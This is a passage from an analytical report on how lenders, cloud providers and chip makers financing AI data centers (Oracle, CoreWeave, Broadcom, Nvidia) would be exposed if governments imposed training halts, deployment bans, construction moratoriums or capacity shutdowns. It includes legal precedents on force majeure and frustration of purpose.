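### From lenders to OpenAI through Oracle

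In Oracle's lease chain, a developer's SPV borrows money and builds a campus. Oracle leases the campus, installs chips and sells the computing to OpenAI. OpenAI pays Oracle with money from its customers and investors. Oracle pays rent to the SPV, which pays the lenders.

OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years (Scott, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*, 2026), an average of $60 billion a year. At the end of August 2026, Oracle had $664 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet recorded (EconoTimes, *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap*, 2026). Oracle does not disclose OpenAI's share of that amount, but the $300 billion contract equals about 45% of it. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), by a critic of Oracle's credit ratings, also puts the share at about 45%.

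A 974-megawatt campus in Washtenaw County, Michigan, shows how the contracts between Oracle and the lenders work. The developer Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone created an SPV to borrow $14 billion. In April 2026 the rating agency KBRA (2026) gave the debt a preliminary rating of BBB, the second-lowest investment-grade rating. An Oracle subsidiary leases all four buildings and pays their running costs, and Oracle itself guarantees the rent. Rent starts on fixed dates, and a late building does not give Oracle the right to cancel.

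KBRA calculated an average coverage ratio of 1.13 for the Michigan debt, and a later release on Business Wire gives 1.14. The SPV could therefore lose about 12% of its income and still cover its payments, almost the same margin as Hyperion's. The Michigan leases last long enough to repay the debt without a renewal, so lenders have less need for a residual value guarantee.

### Five years of income and at least 15 years of rent

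Oracle's leases last much longer than OpenAI's commitment. According to a filing quoted by TechRadar, in November 2025 Oracle had $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. By the end of August 2026, the total had reached $288 billion.

Spread over an average of 17 years, $288 billion is about $17 billion of rent a year. If a five-year customer contract supported each lease, no customer would be committed to covering the last 12 years of rent, about $200 billion. The figure is only a rough guide, because some campuses serve other customers, whose contracts may be longer or shorter. OpenAI could also renew its contracts.

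During the five years, OpenAI's payments should far exceed the rent on the buildings it uses, because they also cover chips and electricity. Afterwards, Oracle would have to find customers for ageing chips or buy new ones, while still owing rent on the buildings. A training halt in the fifth year could do more damage than one in the first, because OpenAI would be free to leave or demand a lower price.

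Some customers have reduced the amount Oracle must borrow for chips by prepaying or supplying their own hardware. Oracle (2026) reported in June that these arrangements covered $75 billion of its large AI contracts. They do not shorten Oracle's leases, and Oracle may have to provide computing later without receiving more cash for the prepaid part.

### Investors grew cautious before any tenant defaulted

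In October 2025, banks led by JPMorgan and MUFG prepared $38 billion of loans for two campuses that Vantage Data Centers was building for Oracle to use in its work with OpenAI. According to findvalue23, $23.25 billion was for the Texas campus and $14.75 billion for the Wisconsin one. Vantage would pay only interest during construction and start repaying the loans once the campuses were operating. The banks had trouble placing the loans with other lenders.

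Blue Owl, the majority owner of the Hyperion venture, withdrew from Oracle's Michigan project. Together with the banks' difficulty, this shows that a signed Oracle lease was no longer enough to satisfy every investor. But the project still went ahead, with Blackstone as one of its backers and an investment-grade rating for its debt, so Blue Owl's withdrawal is weak evidence that investors would refuse to fund Oracle's campuses at any price.

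Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico, gives a better idea of what a construction moratorium might do. Oracle has declared force majeure on the project, which has an $18 billion loan, claiming that an event outside its control prevents it from meeting its obligations (Salas, *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt*, 2026). Oracle could owe rent before the campus exists and has asked to postpone payments, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (*Oracle может начать платить за ЦОД, которого ещё нет*, 2026). Officials delayed another permitting proceeding for the project in October (Searchlight New Mexico, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*, 2026).

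The loan has traded at about 90 cents on the dollar, Dubitsky notes. At that price, lenders to the project have lost about $1.8 billion on paper. In November, an unnamed seller offered $500 million of data-center loans, including some debt tied to the New Mexico site (Ehsan, 2026, *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*).

A national construction moratorium could create the same problem at many sites. Under leases like those in Michigan, Oracle would owe rent from the agreed dates even if the buildings were unfinished. It could not sell computing from those buildings to OpenAI, so it would have to pay the rent from other funds. This would strain Oracle's finances first, even if OpenAI could easily afford the computing.

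### If OpenAI's income or fundraising fell

A deployment ban would cut OpenAI's income, while a training halt might discourage investors who expected their money to fund better models. OpenAI already had some trouble raising money in November 2026, when it closed an $11 billion funding round after reportedly seeking at least $30 billion, according to Dubitsky. The $11 billion would cover about two months of its average payments to Oracle. But the round valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, and at that price it could cover a year of average payments by selling new shares worth about 5% of its value, if it found enough buyers.

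If OpenAI ran short of cash, its contract with Oracle would be the first in the chain to fail. OpenAI would probably first ask to delay or cancel capacity that Oracle had not yet delivered. Oracle would still owe the same rent, because its leases are separate contracts. To pay it, Oracle would have to cut its spending on chips, sell shares, borrow, or use income from its software business.

Oracle's results for the three months to August 2026 give a rough idea of how much that income could cover. Its operations generated $23.1 billion of cash, or $11.7 billion without customer prepayments. If Oracle also lost all $7.4 billion of its cloud infrastructure revenue and saved nothing on costs, it would have $4.3 billion left, equivalent to about $17 billion a year.

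That happens to match the estimated annual rent on the leases that had not begun. In this very harsh case, Oracle could pay its new landlords only by stopping nearly all its investment, and it would have no cash left to repay the $7.6 billion of borrowings due within a year. Realistically, the shortfall would be less severe, because Oracle's costs would fall and many customers would keep paying. The outcome would depend heavily on how quickly Oracle could stop buying equipment, since it spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in those three months.

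Dubitsky estimates that Oracle's AI buildout would be about $172 billion short if customers paid 75% of what they promised, and $514 billion short if they paid 25%. The shortfall would be smaller if Oracle could cancel orders for equipment meant for customers who had stopped paying.

In November 2026, after raising $20 billion by selling debt and shares, Oracle announced that it had all the money it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). It expects positive free cash flow by the second half of its 2028 fiscal year. The announcement addresses doubts about whether Oracle can pay to build the capacity, but not about whether OpenAI can pay to use it.

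The SPVs would miss loan payments only after Oracle stopped paying rent. An SPV with a coverage ratio of 1.13 and no other tenant would then have little time to find a replacement. Developers who needed new loans could run into trouble earlier, because lenders can refuse to fund the next campus while Oracle is still paying rent on the last one.

### What separates Hyperion from the Oracle chain

The law firm Clifford Chance (2026), which advised on both the Hyperion and Michigan deals, classes both as deals in which the debt's rating follows the tenant's credit because the tenant backs the rent. The SPVs have similar cushions, but their tenants have very different finances.

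| | Hyperion | Oracle's Michigan campus |
|---|---|---|
| SPV's debt | $27.3 billion | $14 billion |
| Debt rating at issue | A+ from S&P | BBB from KBRA (preliminary) |
| Debt service coverage ratio | About 1.12 | 1.13 to 1.14 |
| Tenant's recent revenue | $56.3 billion in one quarter | $67 billion in a full fiscal year |
| Tenant's leases that had not begun, across all sites | $183 billion in March 2026 | $288 billion in August 2026 |
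| Tenant's main sources of income | Advertising | Software and cloud computing, with a growing share from OpenAI |

Meta's leases that had not yet begun equaled about ten months of revenue at its early-2026 pace. Oracle's equaled nearly four years of revenue at its mid-2026 pace. Oracle also has less room for a further loss of confidence, because S&P cut its rating in July to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade level.

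Oracle's older businesses give its landlords some protection that an AI lab alone could not. Cloud services brought in about half of Oracle's revenue in the fiscal year ending in May 2026, and the rest came from software, hardware and services, according to Dubitsky. But Oracle signed most of its new leases to serve AI customers, and S&P expects that OpenAI could supply more than a third of its total revenue by fiscal 2028. If AI projects stopped, Oracle would lose much of the revenue it expected to use for rent, while Meta would still have most of its income.

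Van Nieuwerburgh reports that some people in the data-center business argue that losing one tenant would do little harm because many others want the space. He has doubts, and notes that developers often build these campuses to one customer's design, which makes them costly to adapt. Even so, another company might well take over Oracle's campuses if OpenAI alone ran out of money during a shortage of computing. A training halt that applied to every lab would make that much less likely, because the other potential tenants would be cutting back too.

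## Loans secured on chips and guaranteed by vendors

A lender that repossesses a data center can wait years for a new tenant, but chips lose much of their value in that time. Neoclouds still borrow against chips, and their lenders reduce the risk by requiring quick repayment and lending against signed customer contracts. In some of the largest deals of 2026, chip makers and cloud companies also promised to cover part of the lenders' losses, an arrangement known as a vendor guarantee. A broad pause could lead lenders to call on many of these guarantees at the same time.

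### How CoreWeave borrows

CoreWeave rents out computing from 43 data centers and had revenue of $5.1 billion in 2025, mostly from contracts in which customers committed in advance to buy computing. When CoreWeave borrows to serve such a contract, one of its subsidiaries buys the chips and takes out the loan. The customer's payments go toward repaying the loan.

These are delayed-draw term loans. The lenders agree to a maximum, and the subsidiary draws the money as it buys equipment. In May 2024 CoreWeave arranged about $7.5 billion this way. The lenders included funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle, along with the Canadian pension manager CDPQ, according to Schmedders.

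CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives the terms of this facility, which it puts at up to $7.6 billion. The cost of the chip servers limits how much the subsidiary can borrow. Quarterly repayments began in January 2026, and each draw must be repaid in full within five years. The effective interest rate is about 10%. The lenders have first claim on the subsidiary's shares and on nearly everything it owns. CoreWeave, the parent company, guarantees the loan, so the lenders can also pursue it if the chips don't cover the debt.

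Such loans have become cheaper. CoreWeave's first, from July 2023, cost about 15% a year, while those it arranged in 2025 cost about 9%. In March 2026, Moody's rated an $8.5 billion CoreWeave facility A3 and DBRS rated it A (low). It was the first investment-grade loan secured on AI hardware and a customer contract, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026). A $3.1 billion loan in May was the first of its kind that a wide range of investors could buy and trade, according to the same law firm's *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026).

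At the end of 2025, CoreWeave owed $21.6 billion, of which about $9.7 billion was delayed-draw loans. The rest included unsecured notes and financing for equipment and software. Interest equaled about 24% of the year's revenue. The business produced cash to pay it, because its $46 million operating loss included $2.4 billion of depreciation, an accounting charge for ageing equipment that uses no cash. But $6.7 billion of debt was due in 2026, more than CoreWeave's total revenue in 2025. The company could repay that only by growing quickly, selling shares or refinancing.

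CoreWeave's growth depends on new data centers. At the end of 2025, it had contracts for about 3.1 gigawatts of power but was using only about 0.85. Some customer contracts start only when CoreWeave delivers the promised capacity. A construction moratorium could therefore delay the income CoreWeave needs to repay its debt, even if every existing customer kept paying.

### When a loan outlasts the customer's contract

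Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. It has large businesses outside AI and could keep paying through a training halt, but it could also decline to renew its contracts.

CoreWeave has since become less dependent on one customer. At the end of 2025 no customer accounted for more than 35% of its contracted future revenue, compared with 85% a year earlier. This protects CoreWeave if one customer leaves, but less so in a pause, because nine of the ten leading AI model providers use CoreWeave and a training halt could reduce demand from all of them.

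The contracts behind CoreWeave's earlier delayed-draw loans lasted until the loans matured. A $2.6 billion facility from August 2026 runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it average about three. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) attributes the change to lenders' confidence in long-term demand for chips. Schmedders considers the gap of about two years a weakness.

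If CoreWeave drew the full $2.6 billion at once and repaid it evenly, it would still owe about $1 billion when the average contract ended. It would then need new customers for chips that were three years old. A training halt might not cause any missed payments while the original contracts lasted, but it might then leave CoreWeave unable to replace those contracts at a high enough price.

### What the chips would fetch

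Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips with an $8 billion loan, repaid evenly over five years. After two years it owes $4.8 billion. A halt then cuts off its income, and the lenders take and sell the chips.

If the chips fetch 50% of their original cost, the sale raises $5 billion and the lenders recover everything. At 30%, the sale raises $3 billion and leaves the lenders $1.8 billion short. With a guarantee like CoreWeave's, they could claim that amount from the parent company. The parent's unsecured noteholders would be worse off, because they have no first claim on the chips and would compete with the chip lenders for whatever else the parent owned.

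The lenders' risk depends heavily on when the halt begins:

| Halt begins after | Loan still owed | Resale price that repays the loan, as a share of original cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $6.4 billion | 64% |
| 2 years | $4.8 billion | 48% |
| 3 years | $3.2 billion | 32% |
| 4 years | $1.6 billion | 16% |

If the chips lost value evenly over five years, they would be worth 60% of their cost after two years, well above the loan. Throughout the loan, the lenders would lose money only if the resale price fell more than 20% below the value on that schedule. The 50% and 30% figures are not forecasts. Hepp points out in Chicago Booth that nobody yet knows what a used AI chip is worth.

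A pause would lower the resale price of chips because many owners would want to sell when few companies wanted to buy. If one neocloud fails in a strong market, its rivals can buy its chips and rent them to waiting customers. If a training halt covered every lab, those rivals might have idle chips of their own. Potential buyers would also struggle to borrow, since lenders would be taking losses on the same kind of collateral.

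Resale prices can fall by a larger percentage than rents. Suppose a chip rents for $2.50 an hour and costs $0.75 an hour to power, house and maintain, leaving its owner $1.75. If the rent falls by 40% to $1.50, the owner keeps $0.75, or 57% less. A buyer who expected the lower rent to last would pay about 57% less for the chip. That would take the chips in the example from 60% of their original cost to about 26%, well below what the lenders need.

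Instead of selling the chips immediately, lenders could store them until the halt ended or hire another company to run them. Waiting makes sense if the halt lasts a few months, but idle chips keep losing value, so waiting a few years would be expensive. A construction moratorium might instead support resale prices by making working capacity scarce.

### The vehicle that buys chips for Anthropic

The SPV that raised about $35 billion in June 2026 also borrows against chips and a customer's payments, but a chip company guarantees most of the debt. Broadcom supplies the chips, which are Google's TPUs, and the SPV leases them to Anthropic for five years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the structure of the $34.5 billion of debt:

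| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Protection if Anthropic stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Chips, then Broadcom's guarantee |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Chips, then Broadcom's guarantee |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Whatever the chips fetch beyond the senior debt |

Apollo's Atlas SP unit set up the SPV, and other investors bought about half of the debt, according to Quartz (2026). The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with about $24 billion due to be paid out by summer 2027. If a halt stopped deliveries, the lenders would not have to lend against undelivered chips, a protection that Hyperion's bondholders lack.

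If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. After a sale, Broadcom covers any amount still owed to the senior noteholders, up to a reported $29 billion.

Suppose the SPV owes the full $34.5 billion when Anthropic stops paying, and the chips sell for $15 billion. The senior noteholders receive that $15 billion and another $15 billion from Broadcom, so they lose nothing. The junior noteholders lose all $4.5 billion. They would recover something only if the chips sold for more than $30 billion. The SPV's owners, who are repaid last, also lose their investment. In practice, the SPV might never owe the full amount at once, because Anthropic will have started paying before the last chips arrive.

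A training halt alone should not cause this default. If Anthropic's lease payments repaid the debt evenly over five years, they would total roughly $9 billion in the first full year, including interest. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $47 billion by May 2026. That revenue could continue during a training halt. A long deployment ban would be much more dangerous because it could stop much of the revenue while the lease payments remained due.

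Five project companies have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centers. The companies will rent the space to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which will provide it to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying, on terms that vary by project.

At one of these sites, Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment toward the debt. Its promise takes effect only when the lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on the developer, TeraWulf, to finish the buildings. A construction moratorium could therefore leave them with an unfinished project and no claim on Google. The debt carries an interest rate of 7.75%, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that investors still see substantial risk in construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

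### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's chips and owns some of its shares. In September 2025, Nvidia also agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to other customers. The contract is worth $6.3 billion and runs until April 2032, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

This promise would help most if a training halt reduced demand but left the data centers running. However, it averages less than $1 billion a year over the life of the contract, while CoreWeave's interest alone cost $1.2 billion in 2025. It would also cover only part of a large fall in sales.

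The contract gives CoreWeave's lenders less protection than a direct loan guarantee would. Nvidia's obligation depends on CoreWeave meeting delivery and service requirements, which it might be unable to do during a capacity shutdown. The lenders could also lose Nvidia's support just after CoreWeave failed. Converge Digest reports that Nvidia can end the agreement on 30 days' notice after a breach, or if CoreWeave enters insolvency proceedings that are not resolved within 90 days.

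Nvidia has guaranteed much larger sums elsewhere. As of October 25, 2026, it could owe as much as $118 billion under guarantees for its partners, $9.5 billion more than three months earlier, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia pays only if a partner defaults and the other conditions are met. It had paid nothing by that date, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

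Up to $105 billion of the total is for one campus in Ohio, which the developer SB Energy will lease to OpenAI for 20 years. The guarantee covers data-center construction, power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. It protects the parties that finance the site and its power supply, not lenders who finance the chips. It will take effect in phases as data centers become ready for use. Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028, according to Jon Peddie Research. If a pause in 2027 stopped construction, most of the $118 billion would not yet have taken effect.

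The remaining $13 billion covers other partners' obligations. This is much less than the Ohio guarantee, but it has nearly quadrupled from $3.5 billion three months earlier.

*Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, published by The Information, gives a higher total of $171.5 billion and describes Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for companies that buy its chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, breaks that total down into $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments and about $7 billion of investments in AI cloud companies. The commitments date from July and include promises to buy capacity as well as guarantees, so adding the $118 billion to this total would count many of them twice.

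| Company making the promise | What it covers | Most it could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Site and power costs at OpenAI's Ohio campus | $105 billion |
| Nvidia | Other partners' obligations | About $13 billion |
| Nvidia | CoreWeave's unsold capacity | $6.3 billion |
| Broadcom | Senior debt on Anthropic's chips | $29 billion (reported) |
| Google | Part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent on five sites | No published total |

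Nvidia and Broadcom could owe up to about $147 billion combined under their guarantees, excluding promises to buy capacity. Neither company owes that amount today.

### Whether the guarantors could pay during a pause

Hepp objects that Broadcom's guarantee is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it. Anthropic is most likely to default when demand for AI computing is falling, and Broadcom earns much of its money by selling chips to meet that demand. He compares Broadcom to the bond insurers before the 2008–2009 financial crisis. Those insurers had promised to cover losses on mortgage-related investments, but so many of the investments failed together that the insurers' own finances collapsed.

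Nvidia depends even more visibly on AI. It reported that data centers brought in $107.6 billion, or 93%, of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Its investments would also lose value in a pause. Parekh puts them at nearly $100 billion, including stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SB Energy, which all depend on continued AI growth.

The problem is most serious in an industry-wide pause. If only Anthropic failed, Broadcom could take over its lease and look for another user, and Google might want the chips itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, made a similar argument in August 2026, calling the company's platform "fungible and durable" and saying others could use it if a partner changed its plans. A training halt at every lab would leave few other users, as with Oracle's campuses.

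Nvidia has a lot of money to pay with. It earned a profit of $65.3 billion in that quarter alone, so the full $118 billion is less than two quarters of profit at that pace. At the end of July, Nvidia also held about $57 billion in cash and debt securities it could easily sell. The bond insurers had promised far more, relative to their resources, than Nvidia has.

Those profits would shrink in a pause. If Nvidia's data-center revenue fell by 80% while its other revenue, operating expenses and gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) stayed the same, it would still earn about $13 billion a quarter before tax. At that rate, it would take more than two years to earn $118 billion, or a little over one year to cover that amount if Nvidia also used its $57 billion of cash and securities.

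This calculation leaves out falling chip prices, which would reduce Nvidia's margin and the value of its unsold stock. But it also overstates the likely claims on Nvidia, because the Ohio guarantee takes effect gradually and a claim for the full amount at once is very unlikely. Nvidia could probably meet its present guarantees in all but an extreme and lasting halt.

It is harder to be confident about the junior lenders, because no guarantor protects them. They accepted 8.5% interest, 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 noteholders receive, in return for having no guarantee and being repaid later. If they expected to lose everything in a default, and the A2 notes were safe, the extra interest would compensate them for only about a 3% chance of default a year. If they expected to recover part of their money, it would compensate them for a somewhat higher chance.

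Epoch AI finds the junior notes reassuring because they show that investors would lend billions backed only by Anthropic's payments and the chips. It adds that investors assembled much of the financing for Anthropic's buildout in early 2026, before the company's revenue rose sharply, although the chip deal was not announced until June. It concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

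That is good evidence that lenders accept these terms when AI is growing. It is weaker evidence that investors would refinance the same debt during a pause, because the lenders agreed to lend at 8.5% before the autumn market fall, when CoreWeave's bond yields rose above 15%.

Financial trouble at a guarantor could also hurt lenders before anyone defaulted. The senior noteholders accepted low interest because they trusted Broadcom to pay. If a pause damaged Broadcom's credit, the market price of the senior notes would fall even if Anthropic made every lease payment.

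The guarantees may soon become much larger. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend their program to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028, according to Apollo (2026). The first deal, for $35 billion, covers a little over one gigawatt. If later deals cost the same per gigawatt and Broadcom guaranteed the same share, the program could require about $700 billion of financing and expose Broadcom to as much as $580 billion of losses. The companies have not committed to repeating those terms, and earlier debts would shrink as later ones grew. But although Broadcom can cover one $29 billion guarantee, it might not be able to cover twenty of them during the same pause.

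## Whether a government halt excuses anyone from paying

If a government order stops a company from using a data center, the company may argue that it no longer has to pay for it. If a court agrees, the loss moves to the landlord or cloud company, which still owes its own lenders. The wording of the contract settles most such disputes. The common-law doctrines of impracticability and frustration of purpose matter mainly when the contract doesn't cover the situation.

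### What the contracts provide

Lenders are safest when the tenant owes rent in all circumstances, even if the building is late, damaged or no longer useful. Finance lawyers call this a "hell or high water" lease. Meta and Oracle come close to this by promising to pay from fixed dates, whether or not the buildings are finished.

A take-or-pay contract usually gives less protection, because the customer does not have to pay for capacity the supplier fails to provide. Most contracts also have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing.

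The force majeure clause in CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers "government actions or restrictions" but excludes "either party's payment obligations". A halt therefore doesn't excuse OpenAI from paying for computing that CoreWeave delivers. OpenAI owes nothing for service that CoreWeave can't deliver, and after 30 consecutive days it can also cancel the affected order and recover any unused prepayment.

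Whether a customer still has to pay depends on whom the government orders to stop. Suppose OpenAI pays CoreWeave $300 million a month for chips that it uses to train models. If a training halt applies only to OpenAI, CoreWeave can still run the chips, and OpenAI owes the full $300 million. If a regulator instead orders CoreWeave to switch off the chips, OpenAI owes nothing, and CoreWeave loses $300 million a month while its loan payments continue. But OpenAI still has to pay if the order results solely from its own breach of the contract, such as an illegal training run.

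Some of these terms may not apply, because separate order forms override them where the two conflict. CoreWeave did not include those forms in its filing.

CoreWeave's lenders get somewhat better protection from its December 2023 contract with Meta. Only CoreWeave can claim relief for "acts of government" under that contract. Meta must keep paying during an outage until it has lasted for a set period, the length of which is left out of the public version. If Meta broke the contract and CoreWeave ended it, Meta would owe all the remaining fees, minus whatever CoreWeave raised by selling the servers.

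Some contracts also have a change-in-law clause, which sets out who bears the cost when new rules make performance more expensive or illegal. The clause may raise the price, reopen negotiations or let one side end the contract. The main text of the OpenAI contract has no separate change-in-law clause. If a new law required costly inspections but allowed the chips to keep running, CoreWeave would probably bear the cost unless an order form passed it on to OpenAI.

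### Rights to leave and rights to stop lending

A customer with a right to terminate can end its contract whether or not a halt excuses it from paying. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs until May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. Anthropic could therefore leave during a halt after paying about $3.75 billion more.

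That contract is a small part of Anthropic's compute commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. How much Anthropic could cancel in a halt depends on contracts that are mostly private.

A delay can also give a tenant the right to end its lease. At TeraWulf's New York site, Fluidstack can terminate its leases if construction runs more than 180 days past the target date, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026). TeraWulf's bondholders could therefore lose both the tenant and Google's support in a seven-month construction moratorium, unless the leases extend the deadline when a government causes the delay.

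Lenders who have not yet paid out a whole loan also have some protection. Before each draw, the borrower usually has to confirm that it is not in default and that it has not suffered a material adverse change, meaning serious damage to its business. Refusing a draw because of a material adverse change would be legally risky during a short halt, because US courts set a high bar for proving one. Delaware's courts, which hear many merger disputes, did not let a buyer abandon a deal on this ground until 2018.

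A lost customer contract would give lenders a more specific reason to stop lending. One CoreWeave loan agreement, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces, names a March 2025 contract with OpenAI in its definitions. If OpenAI canceled a contract that supported a loan, the lenders would probably not need to argue about the state of the industry.

### Impracticability and frustration of purpose

Impracticability excuses a party when an event that both sides assumed would not happen makes its performance impossible or extremely burdensome. Frustration of purpose excuses a party that can still perform but would get something nearly worthless in return. In the classic English case, *Krell v. Henry* (1903), a man rented rooms to watch a coronation procession, which did not take place as planned because the king fell ill. The court excused him even though he could still pay and the rooms were still available.

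A cloud company that had to switch off its chips could plead impracticability, since US courts generally accept a government order as the kind of event that qualifies. A lab under a training halt would have to plead frustration of purpose instead, because the halt would not prevent it from paying, and courts do not treat a shortage of money as impracticability.

Both arguments are weaker if the parties could have foreseen the event and planned for it. By early 2026, lawmakers in at least eleven states had introduced bills to stop data-center construction, and local governments had enacted more than fifty moratoriums, according to Quinn Emanuel. The export controls that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026 made deployment bans foreseeable too. That week, cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg (2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*) that anyone betting on AI companies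 should have expected the government to intervene. A company that signed a contract after June would struggle to claim that a halt was a surprise.

### How courts treated tenants closed by order in 2020

The closest precedents come from the Covid-19 pandemic, when US governors closed restaurants, shops and gyms, and many tenants stopped paying rent.

*In re Hitz Restaurant Group* is the best-known case in which a force majeure clause helped a tenant. In March 2020 the governor of Illinois barred restaurants from serving customers on their premises. Hitz's lease excused either party when "orders of government" prevented it from performing, but added that "Lack of money shall not be grounds for Force Majeure", according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles. The bankruptcy court decided that the governor's order, not a lack of money, had kept Hitz from paying its rent.

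Hitz could still use its kitchen, about 25% of the space, for takeout, so the court cut the rent by 75% while the order lasted. Loeb & Loeb (2020) point out that this lease, unlike some other commercial leases, did not exclude rent from its force majeure clause. The law firm Pillsbury expected the ruling to have little effect on leases with different wording.

In *UMNV 205–207 Newbury v. Caffé Nero*, a Massachusetts court relied on frustration of purpose instead. According to JD Supra, it held that the café chain owed no rent from March 24 to June 22, 2020, while the state barred customers from eating and drinking inside. LexPlug's *UMNV 205–207 Newbury, LLC v. Caffé Nero Americas Inc* explains that the 15-year lease allowed Caffé Nero to use the premises only as a sit-down café. The state's ban therefore removed the only use the tenant had paid for.

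Most tenants lost. Hunton's *Massachusetts Court*, a law firm's note on the Caffé Nero decision, reports that courts had "by and large rejected" tenants' common-law defenses. In *The Gap v. Ponte Gadea* (2021), a federal court in New York held that Gap still owed rent on Manhattan stores it had closed. A New York appeals court also ruled for the landlord that year in *558 Seventh Avenue v. Times Square Photo*. In *SVAP III Poway Crossings v. Fitness International* (2023), a California appeals court made a gym operator pay rent for months when the state had kept its gym shut. The lease had a force majeure clause, but it did not cover failures the tenant could cure by paying money.

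These cases favor data-center lenders because New York law governs both CoreWeave contracts, and New York courts were strict with tenants. The force majeure clause in the OpenAI contract also does not excuse payments. The California lease had the same exclusion, but Hitz's lease did not.

An AI lab would also have trouble relying on the Caffé Nero decision. OpenAI is allowed to use CoreWeave's chips for its "business operations", which include serving customers as well as training, so it could still put the chips to valuable use during a training halt. The argument would be stronger for a lab whose contract allowed only training, or whose chips could not serve customers efficiently.

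### What each kind of pause would excuse

The table shows how these rules apply to a cloud customer with terms like OpenAI's and to a tenant with an unconditional lease, assuming a training halt or deployment ban binds only the AI lab.

| Kind of pause | Cloud customer | Tenant with an unconditional lease | Where the law is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt | Keeps paying | Keeps paying | Capacity that a contract reserves for training |
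| Construction moratorium | Pays nothing for undelivered capacity and may be able to cancel after 30 days | Pays from the agreed date | A permanent ban on a building that has never opened |
| Deployment ban | Keeps paying | Keeps paying | A ban on everything a lab sells |
| Capacity shutdown | Pays nothing while the chips are off and can cancel after 30 days | Keeps paying | A shutdown with no end date |

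In a capacity shutdown, a cloud company's customers could stop paying while the company still owed rent on the building. Oracle would be in this position if its contract with OpenAI resembled CoreWeave's, but Oracle's contract is not public. A halt that bound only OpenAI would hurt Oracle less, because Oracle could keep charging for the computing as long as OpenAI had the money.

CoreWeave would lose its fees while the chips were off, whether a shutdown lasted three weeks or six. But after six weeks OpenAI could also cancel the order, and CoreWeave might have no customer when the halt ended. OpenAI might use that right only to negotiate a lower price.

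The June 2026 halt did not settle these questions, because it applied to Anthropic's models and the company's suppliers could still deliver computing power. Oracle's force majeure claim over its New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, may show sooner how strictly lenders and courts read these clauses for an unfinished site.

### The Washington Public Power default

Lenders lost the largest US test of a promise to pay for unfinished power plants. The Washington Public Power Supply System was a public agency that built power plants in the Pacific Northwest. In 1976, it got 88 utilities to agree to pay for two of its nuclear plants, numbers 4 and 5, "whether or not any of the Projects are completed, operable or operating". The agency sold $2.25 billion of bonds to investors who relied on that promise.

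The agency canceled both plants in January 1982, when one was 24% complete and the other 16%. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983) attributes the cancellations to rising costs and weak demand. The region's utilities had expected electricity use to grow by 7% a year in the 1970s, but higher prices cut growth to 4%. The 88 utilities now owed about $7 billion over 30 years, including interest, for plants that would never produce power. Many refused to pay, and some sued.

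A trial court held in 1982 that the utilities had to pay, as the contract required. In *Chemical Bank v. WPPSS* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court reversed the part of that ruling on the legal powers of the state's cities and public utility districts. State law allowed them to buy electricity or own power plants, but not to guarantee the debts of someone else's plant in return for electricity they might never receive, so their contracts were void.

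The trial court then ruled for all 88 utilities, according to a later Washington Supreme Court decision in the same dispute, *Chemical Bank v. Washington Public Power Supply System*. The agency formally defaulted in July 1983, when the bondholders' trustee demanded payment, The Christian Science Monitor reported at the time.

Sources differ on how much the bondholders recovered. The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* puts it at about 10 cents on the dollar. The law firm Hagens Berman lists a $700 million settlement of the investors' fraud claims, which would be about 31 cents on the dollar before legal fees. The two figures may count different payments.

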